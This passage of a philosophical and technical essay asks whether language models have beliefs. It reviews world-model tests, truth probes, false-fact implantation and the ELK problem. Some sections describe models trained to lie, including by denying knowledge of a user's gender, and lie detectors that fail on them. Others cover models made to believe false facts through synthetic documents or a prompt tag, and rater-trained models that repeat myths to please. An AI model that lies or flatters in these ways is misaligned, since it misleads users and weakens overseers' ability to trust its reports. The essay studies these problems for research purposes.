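| Shortest after random changes | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A network with a coherent map of the streets could still get some of these low scores. One trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn, which lowers its score for distinguishing situations. When street lengths vary, a taxi's earlier turns may also be a clue to which streets are currently quick, and so to the best route from a junction. But when lengths are fixed, the shortest route from a junction doesn't depend on how the taxi reached it, so the compression score of 0.10 for the network trained on shortest routes is the clearest evidence that it lacked a coherent map.

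The fault affected how well the networks handled detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, as though the taxi had met a detour. When they did this to 1 per cent of turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed 69 per cent of its journeys legally, down from 99 per cent without detours. With detours at 10 per cent of turns, it completed 8 per cent. The network trained on random routes still completed 74 per cent when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

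This supports the idea that varied demands produce more accurate models, but many different goals were not enough. The network trained on shortest routes could be given about 21 million combinations of starting point and destination, but it never had to recover from a wrong turn. The network trained on random routes did better because its training took it to junctions from directions that a sensible driver wouldn't choose. It was also larger and had more data than the network trained on shortest routes, but so did the network trained on shortest routes with random changes, which handled detours even worse than the one trained on shortest routes alone.

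Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in networks that Li and colleagues had trained on the board game Othello. The one trained on random games passed their tests, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when different openings led to the same board. They also gave large language models seating puzzles involving three people. GPT-4 solved all the fully specified puzzles but scored only 0.21 for compression, and the highest compression score for any model was 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how newer models would do.

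For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa's team trained a model on the paths of planets. They then gave it a small amount of new information and tested how it extrapolated to a related question, the force acting on a planet. If the model had learned Newton's laws, its force predictions should have followed them. It predicted planetary paths accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law.

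The failure is less surprising given that Kepler described the orbits of planets decades before Newton explained them. A model can likewise represent where a planet is going without representing any force. Its wrong answers about forces don't show that it had false beliefs about them beforehand, since it may have had none. But a model that had learned Newton's laws could have used them for other problems, and Vafa's team found that models with better scores on this kind of test learned related tasks better.

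### What would settle the question for one system

If a network fails to handle a detour, that can show that it lacks an accurate map, or at least doesn't use one. But a network that handles every detour might have a map or just a very large number of good habits. To find out which, we would have to change something inside the network.

Richens and Everitt describe how Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello and altered it. The network then predicted moves that suited the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the representation guided the network's choices, as a belief does.

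Richens and colleagues worry that this kind of test may be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to such changes is nearly the same as assuming that it has a causal model. The worry is reasonable when proving a theorem about all agents. But someone who alters one network and watches what it does makes no such assumption, and may find that the network doesn't respond sensibly.

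The most informative way to test whether a network that gives directions has a belief about a street would be to find the internal state that represents the street as open, change it to closed, and ask for hundreds of routes. If every route that had used the street now went around it, and the others stayed the same, the network would have a belief about the street that served many goals. If only the routes to one destination changed, it would have something more like a separate habit for each destination, even if all its original directions had been correct.

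## Whether learning to predict text rewards tracking the truth

The networks that predicted taxi routes only had to deal with streets. A language model has to predict text on every subject people write about, and much of that text is mistaken, careless or made up. It isn't obvious that keeping track of what is true helps a model predict what people will write.

### The parrot and the investor

In 2021, Emily Bender and her colleagues called the language model a "stochastic parrot". In a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, they say that it stitches words together according to how words combined in its training data, without any reference to meaning. They say it has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of what its reader is thinking. They don't see how it could have acquired these, since its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

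Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a language model by itself has no notion of truth or falsehood, though it may contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong", but Shanahan thinks you have really asked it which words are likely to come next in human text. It will likewise say that Frodo Baggins went back to "the Shire", and continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second is a fact about a novel and the third is hardly a fact at all, but the model produces all three by predicting likely words.

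He also considers and rejects the reply that training might have produced something like beliefs inside the model because they are the best way to predict text. He says the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, can't be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true, because the model has nothing outside the text to check them against.

Levinstein and Herrmann think this is a mistake. Their investor probably needs beliefs about firms to make money, and a model that only predicts words might likewise need to tell truth from falsehood. They also compare the model to someone predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. She sees only heads and tails, but she can predict them better if she estimates the bias. Estimating facts about the world might similarly help a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann claim only that this is a live possibility. To test it, researchers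 would have to identify the hidden quantities that a model uses, and a sceptic could still ask whether these can be true or false.

Shanahan (2024) later said, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, that readers had misunderstood him and that he hadn't meant to reduce chatbots to "just" next-word predictors that can't have beliefs. He asks when the word "belief" is appropriate. He finds it misleading for a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He thinks it needs caveats even for a simple chatbot, which can't go and look if you ask whether the pot over there is full of water. The need for caveats gradually lessens as systems become able to take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot.

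Many chatbots can now do several of these things, so by Shanahan's account there is less reason for caution now than in 2022. But a system that can check some facts by observation may still have learned errors from its training text, so we need to know what text prediction rewards.

### When a fact helps to predict an answer

Suppose the true answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and many writers answer it. Seventy per cent of them are informed. These writers have a recognisable style and give the true answer 90 per cent of the time. The others answer at random.

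A predictor's loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that appears, here in bits (logarithms to base 2). A predictor that doesn't know the fact can only give both answers a probability of one-half, and it loses 1 bit every time. One that knows the fact and recognises the style gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 when the writer is informed, so its average loss on informed writers is

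0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47.

It still loses 1 bit on each of the others, which makes its overall average 0.7 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.63.

| What the predictor knows | Average loss per answer, in bits |
|---|---|
| Neither the fact nor the style | 1 |
| Only the style | 1 |
| Only the fact | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Recognising which writers know a fact makes that fact more useful for predicting text, but only if the predictor has learned the fact itself.

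Now suppose that every writer says "yes" 90 per cent of the time whatever the truth is, as dinner guests might when their host asks if they liked the food. A predictor loses 0.47 bits per answer whether or not it knows the truth, so training would not reward it for finding out. But knowing the truth can help even when writers are dishonest, as long as their answers depend on it. If the informed writers were liars who gave the *false* answer 90 per cent of the time, a predictor that knew the fact could expect the opposite answer and would again lose 0.63 bits.

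The reward also depends on how often the question comes up. If it appears a thousand times in the training text, a predictor that has learned the fact and the style saves about 370 bits in total. If it appears only once, storing the answer may not be worth the capacity.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that tracking truth could also help a model predict text because false claims tend to appear together. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

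Researchers trained small networks on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as Churchill's nationality followed by "British". In each sequence, either both attributes were right or both were random. If there are very many possible attributes, a network that can tell which kind of sequence it is reading lowers its average loss on the second attribute by 1 bit when half the sequences are right, but by only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. The networks learned to tell the two kinds apart even at 99 per cent. They memorised the right attributes within the first 1,000 training batches and began to separate right sequences from random ones after about 7,500.

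Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The model gave the right answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. We would expect this from a model that treats one false sentence as a sign that more will follow.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, events that annotators had marked as certainly not having happened appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But mentioning such an event need not involve a falsehood, since an article can correctly report that a strike did not take place. The effect is also tiny, since knowing about one such event would lower a predictor's loss on the next by less than a thousandth of a bit. The clustering may be much stronger on the wider internet, where some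 sites specialise in hoaxes.

### What is true and what informed writers say

In the example of the writers, a predictor could store the answer that informed writers usually give, instead of the fact itself, and make exactly the same predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that could replace truth in this way, such as being commonly believed, appearing in textbooks or being accepted by scientists. They raise the problem for people who try to detect truth from a model's internal states, but it applies equally to what training rewards. In the networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the "right" attribute was the one that appeared most often with its subject, so the networks would have learned the same thing if that attribute had been a popular mistake.

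The two predictors perform differently when informed writers share a myth. Suppose this happens on 5 per cent of questions, and 90 per cent of informed writers answer those questions falsely. A predictor that represents only the truth can't distinguish these questions from the rest. Across all questions, informed writers give the true answer 86 per cent of the time, and the predictor's lowest possible average loss is 0.71 bits per answer. A predictor that represents what informed writers say can reduce this to 0.63 bits.

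A model may still benefit from representing the truth if it can work the truth out, as it must with a sum that nobody has written down. Suppose it could work out the true answers to 1,000 questions from a few principles, and people share a myth about 50 of them. It could then store the principles and a list of the 50 exceptions. But if the questions are unrelated, it has to store each answer separately, and storing what people say takes less room than storing both the truth and the exceptions.

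Novels contain many untrue statements, but a model trained to predict text needn't mix these up with what factual texts say. Shanahan says that the difference between Armstrong and Frodo is invisible at the level of what a model does, but predicting well requires tracking that difference, because an elf may appear in the paragraph after Frodo's return and is unlikely to appear in a history of the Apollo programme. Training therefore rewards distinguishing what holds in Tolkien's books from what holds in history books. It provides less incentive to treat one of these as the real world, except that far more texts have to agree with the history books.

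Prediction can't reward a model for knowing facts that leave no trace in text, such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, and it barely rewards knowing facts that people mention very rarely. If a model hasn't learned an obscure official's birthday, it predicts best by spreading its probability over the whole year. When it then has to write a date, it will nearly always write a wrong one, though it may have no false belief about the birthday. Kalai and Vempala have argued that a model whose probabilities match its training text must make things up at a rate that depends on that text.

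In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that even if a language model's internal states represent the world, this does not make them beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. A simple but false picture of the world would therefore not be defective if it made the text easier to learn.

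Hofweber and colleagues are right about the false picture, but their conclusion about belief seems too strong. A false alarm that saves a mouse also does what it was supposed to do, but few people would infer from this that no animal has beliefs. They also think that a model's states can become beliefs if later training rewards it for being truthful. It is a separate question whether such training changes what a model represents or only what it writes.

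### Imitated falsehoods

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, tests whether models repeat falsehoods common among people. The models of the time often did, as the example of the shared myth would lead us to expect. But ordinary text contains many differences in frequency and style, so it is hard to tell why a model repeats a particular falsehood.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) controlled for these differences by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiment, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that matched the text would give the correct solution half of the probability. Earlier studies had usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. If a model gives 50 per cent to the correct answer and spreads the rest evenly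 over ten errors, the correct answer is ten times as probable as any one error, even though it is no more probable than all the errors combined. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every error that could have occurred.

With random errors, the correct solution got 59 per cent in a model with 86 million parameters, and less than half in smaller ones. Models with 474 million parameters gave these results on new problems:

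| Errors in the training text | Probability on the correct solution, as a share of correct and wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | 55% |
| Different errors, in a pattern the model could learn | 43% |
| One consistent false rule | 50% |

The models slightly preferred the truth to random errors, but didn't prefer it to a consistent false rule. The same was true when Krestnikov replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". When four in five solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred it to the truth in 90 per cent of comparisons. The models slightly preferred the truth to one false rule of a different design, an exception Krestnikov can't explain. The result for learnable patterns is also hard to interpret, because the models may only have assigned a lower probability to the correct solution.

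Training didn't reward even the slight preference for the correct solution. That solution made up half of the text, so the loss would have been lowest if the models had given it exactly half of the probability. They presumably gave it more because random errors are hard to learn. A shared myth is easier to learn because everyone makes the same mistake. The models were small and the problems artificial, so we can infer little about large chatbots from the percentages. But they fit the calculation, in which prediction rewards a model for giving each answer as often as people do.

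Newer models can get high scores on TruthfulQA. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a score of about 85 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. But the model used retrieved documents to answer, and like other chatbots, it was also trained to give good answers after it learned to predict text. The questions have been public for years, so they may also have been in its training data. The score therefore doesn't show that learning to predict text now rewards truth over myth.

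### Learning which sources to trust

If some sources are more useful than others for predicting the rest of the text, a model could gain by learning more from those sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that a training text might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Other training texts asked and answered questions about the aliases, and the answers fitted the person named in the definition only if the definition had the first tag.

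The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but without any questions. When asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both sets of definitions about equally well, so the difference was in how it used them. The effect was small. It appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it grew with model size. The researchers couldn't explain why, on one test, the model did even better with definitions that had a tag it had never seen before.

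*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which two news sources gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and other training texts agreed with one source more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers.

These experiments show how a model could come to rely more on an encyclopedia than on an anonymous forum without anyone telling it to. But a source counts as reliable here just for agreeing with the rest of the training text, so if most of that text repeats a myth, a source that corrects it will look unreliable. Trust in a source can also outweigh better evidence. When the first tag was usually but not always right, the model learned more from that tag's wrong definitions than from the second tag's correct ones. Style may matter too. Krestnikov cites work by Li and colleagues which found that models learning from conflicting texts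 favour the more formal ones.

After training, models are often bad at weighing the sources they are given in a prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise a topic from a reliable source and an unreliable one, and told them to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Wikipedia, the *New York Times* or the *Encyclopedia Britannica* and the unreliable one was Reddit, the Reddit text influenced 57 to 87 per cent of the summaries by GPT-4o, o3 and other models from that time.

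In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options after reading which one an "independent predictor" had picked. Both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's choice even when told that it was right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, or that it was never right, which means its choice was certainly wrong. A model that has learned during training which sources to learn from may still be unable to use a plain statement of how reliable a source is.

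### One model and many speakers

Most text comes from people who disagree with each other. To predict a debate between an astronomer and someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a model has to anticipate what both will say, and it may well represent what each of them believes. It could do this without believing either of them. A novelist can also write both parts, but her own views guide what she does when she isn't writing, whereas a model that only predicts text does nothing else that views of its own could guide.

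Shanahan and others have therefore suggested describing chatbots in terms of role play. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) also does this, though it grants that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots. On this view, we can say that a character believes something without saying that the model believes it.

Predicting many speakers could also favour a single picture of the world. Suppose there are 1,000 facts and 100 kinds of speaker. A model could store what each kind of speaker says about each fact, using 100,000 entries. Or it could store each fact once, along with how well informed each kind of speaker is, using 1,100. It would need further entries for myths and specialist knowledge, but it could still save a lot of capacity. The single picture might be of what is generally accepted rather than what is true, although for most facts the two would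 be the same.

Such a picture would come close to being a set of beliefs, since it would represent the world and help guide what the model wrote. But some states might guide the model's answers only when the prompt suggested a particular kind of speaker. By contrast, a person who believes a shop is shut usually still believes it when she starts talking to somebody else.

The variety of speakers also makes a model's probabilities hard to interpret. In the example of the writers, a predictor whose credence that the answer is yes is 1 will still give "yes" a probability of 0.9 if the writer is informed, 0.5 if the writer isn't, and 0.78 if it can't tell which. Asking the model for its own opinion doesn't solve this, because the question is more text to continue, and the model may predict how a helpful assistant would reply. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that no prompt can make a model stop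 predicting text and report what it really thinks.

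## What probes have found about truth inside language models

Some researchers study a language model's internal activations instead of asking it what it believes. Their usual tool is a probe like the one that read junctions from the taxi networks, trained separately from the model. In the procedure Levinstein and Herrmann describe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and feed each one to the model. They record the activations at the last word from one of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. They use the last word because information in these models flows only forwards, so in "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives these numbers but not the statement. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training moves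 its output towards 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If such a probe works, true and false statements differ along some "direction" in the activations. One way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. For example, if two activations average 3 and 1 for true statements and 1 and 2 for false ones, the direction is (2, −1). Researchers can then steer the model by adding this difference to the activations while it is running, or subtracting it, to see whether the answers change.

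A probe that works on new statements shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not be using that information. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can forecast prices very well by reversing whatever he says, but he believes the opposite of her forecasts and will keep buying the wrong shares.

### Four requirements for a belief

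Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | Meaning | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | Try it on settled facts that appear often in text |
| Coherence | It is consistent when sentences are negated, combined or reworded | Compare "The cup is to the right of the dog" with "The dog is to the left of the cup" |
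| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects | Train a probe on cities and try it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Change it and see whether the answers change to match |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given the text it learned from, but they point out that this is much harder to test. They don't expect accuracy on every subject, just as Davidson's interpreter would start with beliefs about rain rather than monetary policy.

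However, an accurate probe may be detecting a property that merely correlates with truth. Researchers can reliably label only claims that nobody seriously disputes, and on those a probe that detected acceptance by scientists would score as well as one that detected truth. Disputed claims might distinguish the two probes, but nobody could be sure of the labels for those claims.

The test for use comes closest to showing whether a state guides what a system does. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which would give some protection, it was probably using that representation. If it recommends the apple or writes nonsense, the change might just have damaged the model.

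### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on statements about animals, capitals, cities, companies, chemical elements and inventions, and tested them on scientific facts. The probe for the last layer classified 82.6 per cent of the facts correctly. But on negations of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it scored only 40.8 per cent, worse than guessing. If it had ignored the word "not" completely, we would expect a score of about 17 per cent. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to its training raised its score on the negated facts to just 52.6 per cent.

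This could happen if, for example, one activation is high for true statements and low for false ones, while another does the same but reverses whenever a sentence contains "not". If few training sentences contain "not", the two activations look nearly the same during training, and the probe may rely on either. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found different directions of truth for positive and negative statements about cities.

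Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that Burns and colleagues had designed to work without any labels. It relies on coherence. The probe receives the activations for a statement and for its negation, and outputs *p* for the first and *q* for the second. Training then reduces the loss

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first part is lowest when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is lowest when one of them is close to 0. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

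On LLaMA 30b the probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent is the lowest possible score for this method. The last-layer probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and about 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which reduces the loss just as well as detecting truth. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many datasets, but their sentence pairs were longer and more structured, and the method was right 62 per cent of the time on the only model they tested of the same general type as LLaMA.

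A better version of the method might ignore the word "not", but coherence would still not pick out truth. For any claim *x*,

Pr(*x* is true and commonly believed) + Pr(*x* is false or not commonly believed) = 1.

A probe could output probabilities of 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation, which correctly sum to 1, even if the probe was not measuring truth.

A stricter test could catch this particular probe. If a claim is true but almost nobody has heard of it, applying "true and commonly believed" in the same way to the claim and its negation should give both a score near 0, so the two scores will not add up to 1. This can't happen in a dataset of well-known facts. Levinstein and Herrmann's other alternatives include "believed by person X", which will pass every test of coherence if X is consistent and has an opinion about everything.

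### Newer probes and steering

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. The large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. The probes worked consistently across subjects when their training data was diverse. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results from attention heads especially encouraging, and think the study supports attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts.

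This is a clear improvement on 2023, and larger models may be part of the reason. A researcher commenting on *How well do truth probes generalise* reported that probes generalised better to new kinds of statement in larger versions of LLaMA-2. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single direction with a probe that can use all the activations, and finds that the single direction misses more when a model has learned fewer of the facts.

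Other work finds less uniformity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for questions that require reasoning. The directions also change with the difficulty of the task, and even with a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. Models may still have a general representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity depends partly on our methods, so a representation scattered across layers would count as more uniform, in their sense, if a theory told us which layer to read for each kind of question.

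A uniform representation also isn't necessarily the one a model uses. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates directions that track truth in many domains from directions that do so in only one. Steering along most of the single-domain directions made models slightly more truthful, but steering along the general direction made them less truthful. The paper suggests that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein want one representation to meet all four requirements, but here different directions meet different requirements.

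Steering experiments can also test too narrowly whether a model uses the direction a probe finds. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering nearly always switched a model's verdict on a statement between true and false, except in models from the Qwen family. This shows that the direction affects a model's answers to questions about whether a statement is true. But a model could have a state that controls those answers and has no effect on what it recommends for the rain. The umbrella test is stronger because its question never mentions truth.

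### Lies from prompts and lies from training

If probes can read beliefs, they should detect when a model writes something it believes is false. In 2026, researchers tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two of the detectors were probes. A third used the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions, and the fourth was a language model that read the reasoning the tested model wrote before answering. When prompts told or pressured the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models.

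The researchers then trained 13 models to lie. Some, for example, used their knowledge of the user's gender when it was relevant, but denied having it when asked. The researchers checked that the models had this knowledge by reading their reasoning and giving them tasks that required it.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts made the original models lie. On the models trained to lie, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65 for the two probes and 0.50 for the third detector. The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had chosen models that revealed their secrets in their reasoning.

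Even a detector that scores 0.65 would raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If it is right about 65 per cent of lies and 65 per cent of honest answers, and one answer in a hundred is a lie, then in 10,000 answers it will flag 65 lies and 3,465 honest answers.

The better of the two probes worked well when a model was prompted to keep the secret about gender, and failed only when the model had been trained to keep it. Training may have changed how the model represented its own answers, or it may have made the denial automatic, so that the model no longer compared it with anything else it represented. In either case, a probe that detects lies in one setting may miss them in another, even if the model has the same knowledge in both.

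### Implanting false facts

If researchers change what a model has learned about a single fact, they can check whether a probe follows the change, and whether the model's behaviour follows it too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

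- a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written
- direct edits to the parameters that associate one thing with another
- further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

Then they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. The prompts and the documents both changed the model's answers on these tasks, but the direct edits mostly failed to.

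The difference between the prompts and the documents appeared when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against it for four turns. The model often abandoned the false fact after the prompts but usually defended it after the documents, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge. Letting a different model think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

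An ordinary truth probe missed this distinction. With either the prompts or the documents, it usually classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. If we relied on the probe, we would say that the model believed a statement it would readily give up a few sentences later.

Slocum and colleagues gave the probes a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the sixtieth. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the falsehoods were implanted through documents, the probes missed all of those about events after the model's original training had ended, and three of the five about earlier events that could plausibly have happened.

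A model may still believe a false fact that a probe can pick out. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts partly to control for this kind of problem, but they accept that the probes could be detecting something other than disbelief.

Training on documents requires a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would treat anything inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They trained it on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the tag. Then they put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from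 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after 100 training facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. When challenged, the model abandoned a false fact more easily than models trained on documents about that one fact.

Sutradhar and Roger accept that a model could learn to act as if the facts in the tag were true without believing them, and that its behaviour can't rule this out. They therefore also used the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. It estimates how activations in the middle of the network would affect the model's final output, and translates this into words. In the original model, the lens produced words such as "false" and "incorrect" much more often for a false fact in the tag than for an empty prompt. In the trained model, it produced such words no more often for false facts than for true ones.

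The lens comes a little closer than an ordinary probe to testing whether the model uses the information in an activation, because it measures what the activation tends to make the model write. But that measurement is only an estimate, and Sutradhar and Roger looked for just one sign of disbelief. They would get the same result if the model had stopped comparing facts in the tag with what it had learned before.

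The model's state also depends on the tag. Sutradhar and Roger chose training settings that left its answers unchanged when the tag was absent. The model might treat New York as the capital of Canada in a conversation with the tag, then write an accurate guide to Ottawa in the next conversation without it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had already found that the output of truth probes depends on the sentences before a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, but suggest that at least some should survive new information within a conversation.

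### What agents do

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal beliefs. In 2024 they could say that language models don't make long-term plans and do little except output text. It also wasn't possible to pay a model for good forecasts. The premise that models' behaviour is too limited is now much weaker. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, reported in May 2026 that the best model it had tested could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. On tasks like these, an agent makes many choices that depend on the same facts.

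Such choices can reveal a credence, much as in the umbrella problem. Suppose an agent is about to run a script that might delete a file that would take an hour to rebuild. If the agent is only trying to save time, it should back up the file whenever its credence that the script will delete it exceeds the backup time in minutes divided by 60. If it makes a backup that takes 3 minutes but skips one that takes 12, its credence is between 0.05 and 0.2. If it has also told the user that the script is perfectly safe, we have some reason to doubt that it believes this.

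But an agent that cares more about files than about time could make the same backup with a much lower credence, and one that always makes short backups may have no credence about the script at all. We would have to vary the task. Suppose the agent reads the script and finds no command that deletes anything. If it then stops making backups, runs the script earlier and spends less time checking the results, one internal state probably guides all three choices.

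Behaviour and probes work best together. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common approach in which researchers list the typical features of a belief, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has beliefs if they find one. It argues that this approach also needs evidence from behaviour. For the script, researchers could look for the state that represents it as dangerous, reverse that state, and see whether the backups, the timing and the checks all changed.

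### Where a truth signal comes from

We can find a truth signal in a model's activations without knowing why training produced it. The signal might be a byproduct of the model learning other differences between true and false sentences that help it predict text. Later training on how to answer questions might also have produced the signal or made it easier to detect.

Accuracy pressure is easier to test for when researchers know exactly which credences a good predictor should have. Suppose a hidden machine moves at random between several states and prints a symbol each time. Someone who knows its rules can use the symbols so far to work out how probable each state is. These credences may contain more information than she needs to predict the next symbol, because two states might be equally likely to print an A next but differ in what they print after that.

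*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary language models read long strings of symbols from 40 such processes. Simple probes could recover the correct credences about the hidden states from the models' activations. The activations also carried more information about these credences than the next-symbol probabilities did, by an amount that matched the theory for each process.

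This is good evidence that training to predict text can produce something like accurate credences about the hidden cause of what a model reads. It fits the argument that prediction rewards tracking whatever helps to predict. But the symbols in this experiment come from the machine's state, while ordinary text comes from writers, who may be wrong about the world.

The implanted facts show that a model's internal states can follow text that is wrong. When the claims were plausible, documents were enough to make probes classify false statements as true. This isn't evidence against accuracy pressure, since a careful person would probably also believe thousands of consistent articles about an event she couldn't check any other way.

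Gravity is a better test, because a model can check a false law of gravity against much of the other physics it has learned. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than the correct inverse square law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong with the passage, the model could identify the law as false.

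## Whether training on approval and test scores changes beliefs or only answers

Most chatbots get further training after they have learned to predict text. Suppose a model has learned from medical papers that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive, but two-thirds of the people who rate its answers think it does. They prefer answers that agree with them, and after enough training on their ratings the model repeats the myth.

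The training may have made the model's belief about sugar less accurate, or the model may still represent the truth and have only learned to give a different answer. The difference would matter when no rater is involved. Suppose the model is asked to forecast an experiment that gives half the children sugar and half a sweetener. A model with a changed belief would predict that the two groups will behave differently, while one that had only learned to agree with people might not.

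If training changes only a model's answers, we should expect training to favour accurate beliefs about the rater as well as the world. A model that repeats the myth about sugar to everyone gets approval from two-thirds of the raters, but one that can infer a questioner's views from the wording of the question can get approval from all of them. It also needs accurate beliefs about the facts, because raters will catch some of its mistakes. But if every rater believed the myth, retaining the truth about sugar would not improve the model's ratings, and training might overwrite it.

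### What is so and what a person would conclude

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answer.

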